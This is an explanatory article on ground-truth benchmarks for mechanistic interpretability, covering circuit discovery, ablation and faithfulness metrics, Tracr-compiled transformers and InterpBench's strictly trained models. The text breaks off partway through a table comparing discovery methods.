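# Ground-truth benchmarks for interpretability: circuits built into models and systems not built to be explained

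## Why an explanation of a network needs a known answer to be checked

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and an automatic training process sets their constants, called weights. People design the training, but nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this work with behavioural testing, which uses only pairs of inputs and outputs.

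An interpretability method produces a claim, for instance that one part of a language model picks out a year in a sentence and another part favours later years. Such a claim can be convincing but false. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. People gave the same pattern of activity inside the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which body of text their examples came from. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an input produced highlights that did not depend on the model. Researchers can often find a plausible interpretation even for an arbitrarily chosen pattern of activity.

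One way to catch such errors is to test the method on a system that somebody already understands. *Ground truth* here means knowledge of how a system computes that people obtained independently of the method being tested. It is scarce because nobody understands the networks that people most want explained, and the systems that have it tend to be small or artificial.

### A transformer as a graph

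Much of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream* and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") transform the information at each token separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after n layers is a plain sum:

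hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, aₖ is what the attention heads in layer k add, and mₖ is what that layer's MLP adds.

Because the terms of a sum stay separate, one can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. A *circuit* is a subset of these components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with a number above 17. ACDC, the search program that Conmy and colleagues wrote, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 68 edges. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, cutting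 one edge at a time. It makes a cut permanent if the match with the full model's output worsens by less than a set amount. Researchers call such automatic search *circuit discovery*.

Heads and MLP layers are convenient units, but they may not be the natural ones. Single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If the hypothesis is right, removing one component will usually disturb several computations.

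### Cutting and swapping

To test a circuit, researchers interfere with the model while it runs. *Ablation* replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input, which is called resampling. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this choice matters. Zeros can push a model far from any state it normally enters. Averages and resampled values remove only the information that varies between the inputs. If every input is a sentence that ends in a name, for example, they remove the information about which name it is but keep the information that a name comes next. The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what the circuit has to explain.

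An *interchange intervention* makes the same replacement, but to find out what information the replaced values carry. Researchers run the model on "the capital of France is" and replace chosen internal values with the ones from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those values carry the information about the country.

*Faithfulness* is how closely the model's output matches the original after one ablates everything outside a proposed circuit. A common version measures the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one. If the gap is 4 in the intact model and 3 after the ablation, the circuit recovers 75 per cent of the gap.

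### A faithful circuit that the network does not use

A simple example is a network with three components, A, B and C, that takes a single number as input. A copies the input. B subtracts A's output from the input. C adds the outputs of A and B to give the network's output, which therefore equals the input. The table shows several runs on the input 4.

| Run on input 4 | A writes | B writes | Output |
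|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B set to zero | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A set to zero | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A set to its value on input 7 | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| A cut off from C only | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating B leaves a circuit made of A and C, and ablating A leaves one made of B and C. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 100 per cent, whether the ablation uses zeros, averages or resampled values. The second matches the full output because B corrects any shortfall or excess. Yet in ordinary running B writes 0 on every input, and the whole output comes from A. Removing A does not reveal this, because B keeps the output at 4.

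The intervention in the last row does distinguish the two circuits. It cuts only the connection from A to C, leaving the one from A to B intact, and the output drops to 0. Someone who has the three formulas can choose that test, but an investigator with 32,000 edges and no formulas has no way of knowing which of the many possible interventions would distinguish one candidate circuit from another.

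Components similar to B occur in language models. Researchers call this backup behaviour or, when the model compensates after an intervention, the hydra effect. The wider problem is *identifiability*, or whether the evidence supports only one explanation of a given kind. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuits non-unique when two different ones are both faithful within a set tolerance, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

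Using faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits has a related weakness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four discovery methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness matched the model's answers less often on fresh inputs. They attribute this partly to what they call context distortion: changing everything around a circuit gives its components inputs that they never receive when the model runs normally, as happens to B when A is at zero. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices, though the researchers had picked these cases for the purpose. Their standard for the better circuit is also behavioural. It counts matching answers while the rest of the model runs on resampled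 values, so the circuit made of B and C would get full marks.

### Scoring a method against an answer key

When the true circuit is known, researchers can check a method's answer edge by edge. The small network has five edges: input→A, input→B, A→B, A→C and B→C. Suppose the true circuit is input→A and A→C. A discovery method typically ranks edges by importance, and Conmy and colleagues grade the ranking by the area under a curve that plots the fraction of true edges found against the fraction of false edges included. This area, the *AUROC*, equals the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

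Suppose a method gives A→C an importance of 0.9, input→B 0.7, input→A 0.6, B→C 0.2 and A→B 0.1. The true edges are A→C and input→A, and the other three are false, which makes six pairs of one true and one false edge. A→C ranks above all three false edges and input→A ranks above two of them. The method therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

A crude method that one could run on this network does much worse. It sets each edge to zero by itself, on input 4, and scores the edge by how much the output changes. Cutting A→C, input→B or A→B changes the output by 4, while cutting input→A or B→C does not change it. If ties count as half, the true edges score higher in 2.5 of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

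It is debatable whether the method deserves that mark. B stays at zero only while it receives both of its inputs, so input→B and A→B arguably belong to the circuit too. If the answer key includes them, the same scores rank 3.5 of four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.88. Knowing the network's formulas therefore does not settle which edges to count. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Three discovery methods scored imperfectly against the answer key that Conmy and colleagues had used, but perfectly against a key that left out the edges that matter only under zero ablation.

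A high AUROC can also be misleading when the graph is large. If a graph has 32,000 edges, few of them true, and the AUROC is 0.99, the average true edge still ranks below about 320 false ones.

### What a good score can support

People draw three conclusions from a good score, and each needs a different amount of evidence. The first is that the method's code works. Almost any model is enough to test this, because a sign error or a mislabelled layer spoils the result even on a trivial circuit.

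To conclude that the method finds the truth in the test system, we also need a correct answer key in the same units as the method's output, and a score that penalises wrong circuits. Faithfulness failed to do this for B and C.

A score on a test system cannot by itself show whether the method would also find the truth in a deployed model. Deployed language models start out as *naturally trained models*, which are trained to perform a task and not to have any chosen internal structure. Applying a result to them requires an argument that they resemble the test system in whatever makes the method succeed or fail. Relevant features could include superposition and backup components. If a method has been tested only on networks without backup components, it has not been tested on the case that would mislead it. Bad scores need the same scrutiny, because they may result from an error in the answer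 key or some oddity of the test system.

### Task, behaviour and mechanism

People can easily mistake a description of a model's task for an answer key. The *task* is what the model is supposed to do. Its *behaviour* is what it does, mistakes included. The *mechanism* is the series of internal steps that produces the behaviour. These differences matter for a benchmark, although the literature uses the words loosely, and Conmy and colleagues say that they use "task" and "behavior" interchangeably.

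Knowing what task a network performs is not enough to check an explanation of how it does so. A small transformer can learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Sharkey and colleagues recall that the trained network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and that researchers understood this only in retrospect. Someone who assumed that the network adds and carries, as people do, would have rejected the correct explanation.

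A model may also use several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. The circuit found on each variant stayed faithful on the other in only 43 pairs. Because the test again measured faithfulness, it is stronger evidence that the circuits transfer poorly than that the mechanisms differ, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that each task has a single correct answer.

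### Where known answers come from

Researchers have obtained known answers in six main ways. The table includes Tracr as well as InterpBench, a set of transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit.

| Source of the answer | What people know | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Written weights (Tracr) | Every step, because a program specifies it | Training may never produce such a network |
| Weights trained towards a circuit (InterpBench) | Which component carries which step | Other routes to the output may remain |
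| Planted features or behaviours | One thing the model has learned, such as a shortcut | How the model computes it stays open |
| An engineered machine (a game console's processor) | The design of the hardware | It is not a neural network |
| A network decoded afterwards (modular addition) | A mechanism that analysts worked out and then tested | The analysts may have missed part of it |
| A human-proposed circuit in a language model (the 1517 example) | The components that researchers hold responsible | The evidence comes from interventions like those under test |

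Tracr and InterpBench supply *planted circuits*, which a model's makers built into it on purpose. Nobody built the console's processor or the modular-addition network for the test, so analysts can use them only if they have a *recovered mechanism*, an account worked out afterwards and checked by independent means. The circuits proposed for language models meet that standard least well. Conmy and colleagues, who used several of these circuits as answer keys, concede that they are likely to include unnecessary edges and lack important ones, so a discovery method that disagreed with the key may sometimes have been right.

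## Transformers compiled from a written program

The circuits proposed for language models may be unreliable as ground truth, so one alternative is to build a network that implements a known algorithm. Setting thousands of weights by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers write a short program and use a compiler to turn it into weights. Most of this work uses the programming language RASP and the compiler Tracr.

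### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP) to describe the computations a transformer can perform, without referring to its weights. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value for each input token. The built-in variables are *tokens*, which holds the input, and *indices*, which holds the positions, counted from 0. For the input "hey", *tokens* is h, e, y and *indices* is 0, 1, 2.

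A program builds new variables out of these. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, so indices + 1 gives 1, 2, 3. These operations correspond to MLP layers, which also handle one token at a time. A program moves information between positions with *select* and *aggregate*, which together correspond to an attention head. Select compares every position with every other and produces a grid of yes-or-no entries that determines which positions each position reads from. Aggregate then averages the values at those positions. If each position reads from itself and everything before it, and the values are 4, 8 and 6, the result is 4, 6 and 6.

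RASP excludes operations that a transformer cannot perform. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position reads from another can depend only on the values at those two positions. Weiss and colleagues used RASP to predict how many layers and heads a task needs, then trained transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks. Most reached an accuracy of at least 99.5 per cent. They did not turn the programs into weights.

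### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied that step. Their main example is a program called frac_prevs, which computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", counting the current one:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first traces the program into a graph of its operations. Here is_x depends on *tokens*, and frac_prevs depends on is_x and *indices*. The compiler then lists the values each variable could take. This list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. For inputs of up to three tokens, is_x can be 0 or 1, and frac_prevs can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

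Next, Tracr translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-made parts. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block. For is_x, the block acts as a lookup table that returns 1 for "x" and 0 for any other token. A select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. One matrix in the head encodes the select, which sets where to read. Another encodes the aggregate, which sets the variable to read and where to write the result.

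Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers by rules of thumb. A block must come after the blocks that supply its inputs, and attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention. The frac_prevs head needs is_x, so it must come after an MLP layer. The finished model therefore has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that models compiled this way often have more layers than they need.

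Every variable also gets its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and keeps it through every layer. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension that holds the number. The frac_prevs model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Finally, Tracr writes the weight matrices in the format of a standard transformer without the rescaling step called layer norm.

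### A run on four tokens

Lindner and colleagues trace the model on the input x, a, c, x, preceded by the beginning-of-sequence marker that Tracr requires for every input.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| First MLP layer writes is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer reads is_x from | x | x, a | x, a, c | x, a, c, x |
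| Second attention layer writes frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second MLP layer | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The averaging in the second attention layer works as follows. An attention head gives every position a score and turns the scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Tracr by default gives selected positions a score of 100 and unselected ones 0. In this program the marker gets 50. At the token c, the first three tokens are selected and the last is not, so each selected token gets the weight

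e¹⁰⁰ / (3e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 1/3

and the average of is_x is (1 + 0 + 0)/3. The marker's weight is smaller by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. It matters only when a program selects nothing. The weights in a head must add up to 1, so in that case they have to go somewhere, and they go to the marker.

With this much knowledge, one can predict the result of any intervention. If a researcher runs the model on x, a, c, x but replaces the value of is_x at the second token with its value from a run on x, x, c, x, the output must change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. An explanation that predicts anything else is wrong. The program also yields a circuit: the first MLP layer reads the token, the second attention layer reads is_x and the positions, and the output reads frac_prevs. The remaining difficulty, which Miller and colleagues found, is that a few further edges belong to the circuit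 under one kind of ablation but not another.

### What the compiled models are for

Lindner and colleagues proposed four uses for compiled models. The main one is to test interpretability tools, and eventually to build a library of test cases for them. They give the example of probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some feature from a layer's activations. Researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that the layer represents the feature, and in a compiled model they can check whether it does. In the frac_prevs model, a probe for is_x would succeed on the input embedding because the dimension for the token "x" already carries the same information, even though the model has not yet computed the variable is_x.

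Researchers could also swap a compiled part into a trained model to test whether they have understood the part it replaces. Compiled models can also be used for teaching, since they show in full detail one way a transformer could carry out an algorithm. Finally, they can be used to study a single phenomenon in isolation, as *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) does for the choice of coordinates used to describe a model. Suppose a model reports whether the symbol A comes just before the symbol B. A single coordinate meaning "AB detected" gives the answer directly, but with separate coordinates for "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B", getting the answer requires multiplying the two. A method that looks for additive effects may therefore succeed or fail depending on the description, even though the computation is the same. Because Tracr labels its coordinates by variable, researchers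 can switch between descriptions of a known computation.

### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues used their own models to study superposition, the crowding of features into too few dimensions. A compiled model has none, so they forced it. They inserted a matrix W that squeezes the original stream of D dimensions into a smaller stream of d dimensions, with every layer reading and writing through the same matrix. They froze all the other weights and trained only W, to minimise

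(error in the output) + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ its output in the compressed one. The second term penalises the compressed model for reaching the right answer by different internal steps.

The frac_prevs model did its task about as well after training compressed it from 14 dimensions to 6. In a version compressed to 8 dimensions, the token "x", is_x and frac_prevs mostly had their own directions. Training had dropped the tokens a, b and c, since the task does not require telling them apart. The positions shared directions, as earlier work on superposition would predict for features that never occur together. More surprisingly, is_x and the token "x" overlapped, apparently because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, did not separate the needed features from the useless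 ones like this.

The result was more troubling for a second program, which sorts a list of different numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one and moving it to that position. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the variable for the target position. The compiler had given this variable one dimension for each possible position, but the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

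So training had changed the mechanism even though most of the weights were frozen and the loss penalised such changes. The compiler's labels no longer described the mechanism exactly. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for adding compression to Tracr, but also an opportunity to learn how networks tend to represent things. For benchmarks, it means that making a compiled model more realistic can remove some of the certainty that was the reason for compiling it.

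Lindner and colleagues concede other limits in expressivity, efficiency and realism. RASP programs produce definite outputs, whereas a language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and many of its components only slightly raise or lower some of those probabilities. A RASP selector also either reads from a position or does not, while a trained head can weight positions unevenly. Compiled models are inefficient because each variable occupies its subspace in every layer, even where nothing uses it. They are also less realistic because their layers come from a library rather than from training. A better compiler could fix some of this, but Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to compile a full language model. They advise treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

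### Getting enough programs

Even a minimal test requires many models, and few people can write RASP. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write the programs. They chose 121 simple algorithms, such as replacing each element of a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. To count as correct, a program had to run, agree with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator, compile, and still give the right outputs as a transformer.

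OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo got 57 of 101 programs right when given a description of RASP, 20 worked examples and up to five attempts at each program. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time when asked for the same algorithms in Python, so the obstacle was the unfamiliar language. The RASP programs it got right were mostly easy ones. When Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each program by its number of RASP functions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.29 out of 1, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.31. The researchers wrote the missing programs themselves. Most programs in the finished set use about six RASP functions, though the longest uses 43. The largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

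Two years later, the supply of hand-written networks looks much less like a bottleneck. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents set the weights directly in code, without RASP or training. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, reached 100 per cent accuracy on 2,000 new examples. These results are not directly comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's, because the agents saw their accuracy after each attempt and could revise their work 30 times or more.

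The agents also wrote networks for tasks that nobody would put in RASP. One classifies sentences as favourable or unfavourable using 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses favourable words after a negation. It is crude, but it does much better than always giving the most common answer.

No compiler guarantees that the labels in such networks are right, but Mehta and colleagues offer a check. An agent described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt the network from that description. On the algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt networks were all fully accurate and had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with about 2,000 times as many for networks built without the description. The descriptions evidently convey the design. But two networks with similar accuracy and size may still compute in different ways, so anyone who wants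 to use these networks as ground truth should also compare the internal steps.

### Reading the program back

A compiler can produce many examples for training a network to reverse the compilation. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated and compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines. They then trained a transformer as a decompiler to reconstruct each program from its weight matrices.

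The decompiler was tested on 1,000 further programs in two ways. In the easier test, it received the correct program up to the current point and only had to supply the next piece. It reproduced 30 per cent of the programs exactly, and 41 per cent of its outputs behaved like the original. In the second test, it had to build on its own earlier output, as it would in use. Here 26 per cent were exact and 73 per cent behaved like the original. The abstract reports "more than 30%" exact, from the first test, and "more than 70%" equivalent, from the second, so neither test achieved both.

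The gap between 26 and 73 per cent means that nearly half of the outputs were different programs that gave the same answers as the originals. In one case, one program took the absolute value of a variable and the other replaced negative values with zero. The variable was a count and could never be negative, so the difference had no effect. In other cases the programs may differ in substance. Thurnherr and Riesen also point out that two different programs can compile to identical weights. If that happens, an exact match is too strict a standard, because the decompiler cannot determine from the weights which program was the original. Equivalent behaviour is too loose a standard, as it is for any explanation, because different computations can produce the same outputs.

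The decompiler also does not transfer to trained networks as it stands. It has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles, and it was trained on weights that are mostly zero, whereas trained networks have dense weights.

### Perfect scores

Circuit-discovery methods do very well on compiled models. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered the full circuits of their compiled models when it used zero ablation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) presents a method that learns which edges to keep. The method perfectly recovered the circuits of two programs, one that computes a proportion and one that reverses a list. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an AUROC of 1.0 on all four of its compiled tasks.

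These results show that the method and its code return the right answer when every weight is known. This rules out bugs and many conceptual mistakes, and the test takes very little work. But if every method gets a perfect score, the test cannot show which is better, and ACDC's results on language models are much more mixed. Conmy and colleagues found that on these models it missed components that work against the right answer, and that its results varied considerably with its settings.

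One reason for the high scores is that most of the weights and activations in compiled models are zero. Half the layers of the frac_prevs model write nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* counts a part of an attention head as belonging to the true circuit if it writes something non-trivial to the residual stream, so one could get a perfect score by listing the parts whose output is not zero. This would not work for a trained network, where nearly everything is active to some degree and much of the activity is unrelated to the task.

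The separate directions also make the test easier. In a compiled model, is_x has its own dimension, so a method that examines dimensions one at a time will find it. If features overlap in trained networks, the same method might find only mixtures. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the coordinates to hide the variables. This would preserve the computation but prevent anyone from reading the variables off individual dimensions. It would not create superposition, because the variables would still be at right angles to one another. A compiled model also has no backup components unless the programmer writes them in.

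Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that failing the test still counts against a method, because one that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. This is mostly persuasive, but Lindner and colleagues allow that some methods might rely on features that only real models have. For example, the sparse-autoencoder method normally contrasts inputs that engage a circuit with inputs that do not. A compiled model performs a single task on every input, so the method's developers had to adapt the procedure. A method that failed because it lacked such a contrast might still work on a language model.

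The last limitation is that every answer is a program somebody could write, and trained networks may not learn such programs. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to sort, a single layer did as well as the two that their RASP program required. The network had apparently exploited the small alphabet by counting how often each symbol occurred and deriving the order from the counts. A person could have written that program too, but Weiss and colleagues had not thought of it. On harder tasks, what networks learn is likely to differ more from what people would write.

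Some evidence suggests that the gap between compiled and trained transformers is not always wide. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted short programs from small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, they succeeded with 9 of the 14 models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, and with none of the three that did not. They take these failures as a sign that the models contain no short program, but concede that the method can miss one that exists. Without an answer key for those networks, it is hard to tell which happened.

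## Transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit

Compiled transformers have known circuits but look little like ordinarily trained ones, whose circuits are unknown. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the advantages of both by using compiled transformers as blueprints for training new ones. They trained the new transformers by gradient descent, the standard process that adjusts weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss penalised wrong answers, as usual, but also penalised networks that computed the right answers differently from the blueprint.

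### Training on swaps

The method extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2022. Researchers normally use interchange interventions to test an explanation of a trained network. In IIT, they make the same interventions during training and adjust the weights until the network responds as the explanation predicts.

IIT trains a transformer, the low-level model L, to match a high-level model H that carries out the chosen computation. In most of this work, H is a compiled transformer. The researchers assign each variable V of H to one or more components of L, written Π(V), and draw two inputs, a base b and a source s. Both models then run on b, except that V in H and Π(V) in L take the values they would have on s. The loss measures the difference between the two outputs.

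For example, one program computes the fraction of opening tokens so far minus the fraction of closing tokens. On an input with two opening tokens and one closing token, the fractions at the last position are 2/3 and 1/3, so the output there is 1/3. On ") ) (" they are 1/3 and 2/3, and the output is −1/3. If H runs on the first input but takes the closing fraction from the second, it outputs 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, which neither input produces on its own. L must also output 0 when the same swap is made in its corresponding component. A network that had learned the right answers without representing the two fractions separately would fail this test.

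Gupta and colleagues call their extension strict IIT, or SIIT, and it uses three losses. Let L[b] be the output of L on b, and L[b, U ← s] its output when component U takes its value from s. Let y(b) be the correct answer and D a measure of the difference between two outputs. Then

behaviour loss = D(L[b], y(b))

interchange loss = D(L[b, Π(V) ← s], H[b, V ← s])

strictness loss = D(L[b, U ← s], y(b))

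where V is a randomly chosen variable of H and U a randomly chosen component of L outside the circuit. The behaviour loss trains the network to give the right answers when nobody interferes with it. The interchange loss trains the assigned components to carry the intended values. Only the strictness loss is new, and it trains the network to keep its answer when a component outside the circuit receives a value from another input.

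### Why the interchange loss is not enough

Gupta and colleagues explain the need for strictness with the function 3x + 2 and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose A, the component in the circuit, copies the input x. B doubles A's output, C always writes 2, and the network's output is the sum of all three. For the input 4, they write 4, 8 and 2, which add up to the correct answer, 14.

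This network has an interchange loss of zero. If A takes its value from the input 7, B doubles the new value and the output is 7 + 14 + 2 = 23, as the formula requires. But B supplies 14 of the 21 that make up 3x, although the answer key leaves B out. The interchange loss cannot detect this because IIT never swaps B. Strict training also swaps B, which could produce a network in which A computes 3x by itself and B writes 0.

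| Run on input 4 | Required output | B doubles A | A computes 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| A takes its value from input 7 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| B takes its value from input 7 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| C takes its value from input 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| C set to zero | (not part of training) | 12 | 12 |

Strict training doesn't remove C because C writes the same number on every input, so swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. Setting C to zero still changes the model's output. Gupta and colleagues point out that the strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to make a constant contribution. The loss also constrains such components only on inputs like those in training.

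The inventors of IIT had argued that a loss of zero makes the high-level model an exact abstraction of the network. On a web page about the project, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues, 2024), first author Rohan Gupta objects that the definition they relied on covers interventions on every part of the network, whereas their loss covers only the assigned parts. His team tried freezing the weights outside the circuit and blocking the training signal there, but neither worked as well as the strictness loss. He suspects that untrained components kept adding noise to the small residual stream, and notes that strict training greatly reduced the size of some components' outputs.

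When Gupta and colleagues trained models without the strictness loss, many components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. With it, swapping any one component outside the circuit changed at most 9 per cent of outputs in the worst of 16 models, and almost none in most of the others.

### The InterpBench models

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers. Gupta and colleagues count 85 based on compiled programs and one based on a circuit from the research literature, although later users of the collection count 84 of the first kind and two of the second. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the 85 programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The main evaluation uses 16 of the models, whose tasks include removing repeated tokens, detecting spam keywords and computing the fraction of previous tokens that meet a condition (frac_prevs).

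The new transformers have up to four attention heads in each layer, where the compiled ones usually have one or two, so a discovery method has extra heads to reject. Gupta and colleagues assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each MLP layer to its counterpart. They trained the 16 main models until each scored 100 per cent on two intervention measures, tested on inputs held back from training. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is how often the trained model and the blueprint give the same output after the same swap. The strict version is how often the trained model's output stays the same after a swap outside the circuit. Most of the 69 models they added later score just below 100 per cent on at least one measure.

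Even with a perfect score, some components in the official circuit may do nothing important. In the model that repeats its input, swapping one component of the official circuit changed almost no outputs. A discovery method that leaves this component out loses marks, even though leaving it out may be correct.

The circuit from the literature performs *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers had proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 Small. Gupta and colleagues wrote a simplified version with three steps. The first finds the earlier position of a repeated token, the second passes the repeated name on, and the third raises the scores of all names except the repeated one. They assigned each step to a whole layer of a transformer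 with six layers and four heads per layer. The training worked, so researchers can also plant a circuit not written in RASP. This result does not show that GPT-2 Small uses the three-step version, and a whole layer is a much coarser unit than one head.

### How natural the trained models are

Gupta and colleagues compared their models with transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the frac_prevs models, they compared the distributions of weights in the first MLP layer using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They also compared how the models respond to ablation. They ran ACDC with a range of settings, replaced every component left out of the resulting circuit with its average output, and measured the model's accuracy. They then calculated how closely the changes in accuracy across settings matched those of the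 ordinary model.

| Model | Weights: divergence from the ordinary model | Ablation: correlation with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of trained model are much closer to the ordinary one than the compiled model is. The IIT models are slightly closer than the strict ones, so strictness may reduce realism somewhat, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a substantial claim. ACDC also usually found the circuits more easily in compiled models than in their trained counterparts.

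These are fairly weak tests of realism. A histogram ignores how the weights are arranged, so shuffling the weights in a layer would destroy the computation without changing the histogram. The ablation test is more relevant because it measures how the models behave when a discovery method ablates their components. But the ordinary models in the comparison are also small and perform a single task, so a good match with them is little evidence of similarity to a language model, which does many things with the same components.

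In the planted version of the indirect-object circuit, swapping a component changed the answer between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. When Gupta and colleagues made the same kind of swap in GPT-2 Small, components of the proposed circuit changed the answer only 2.8 per cent of the time on average, and some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. They suggest that the computation in GPT-2 Small may be more spread out or more redundant. Either way, the planted circuit is a much easier test for interpretability methods. Strict training concentrates the task in a few components and stops the rest from affecting the answer, which makes the correct circuit clear but also removes much of what makes language models hard to interpret.

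### Which methods find the circuits

The main test compared five discovery methods. ACDC, described earlier, cuts edges one at a time. *Subnetwork probing* uses gradient descent to learn a mask that selects which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. The third method is a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges instead. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing each edge's value, without actually replacing it, by multiplying the change in value by the gradient (the rate at which the loss responds to a very small change in that value). The fifth method, EAP with integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the original value and the replacement.

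Gupta and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each method on each of the 16 models. The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC for ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen AUROC for the other method, with ties counting as half.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
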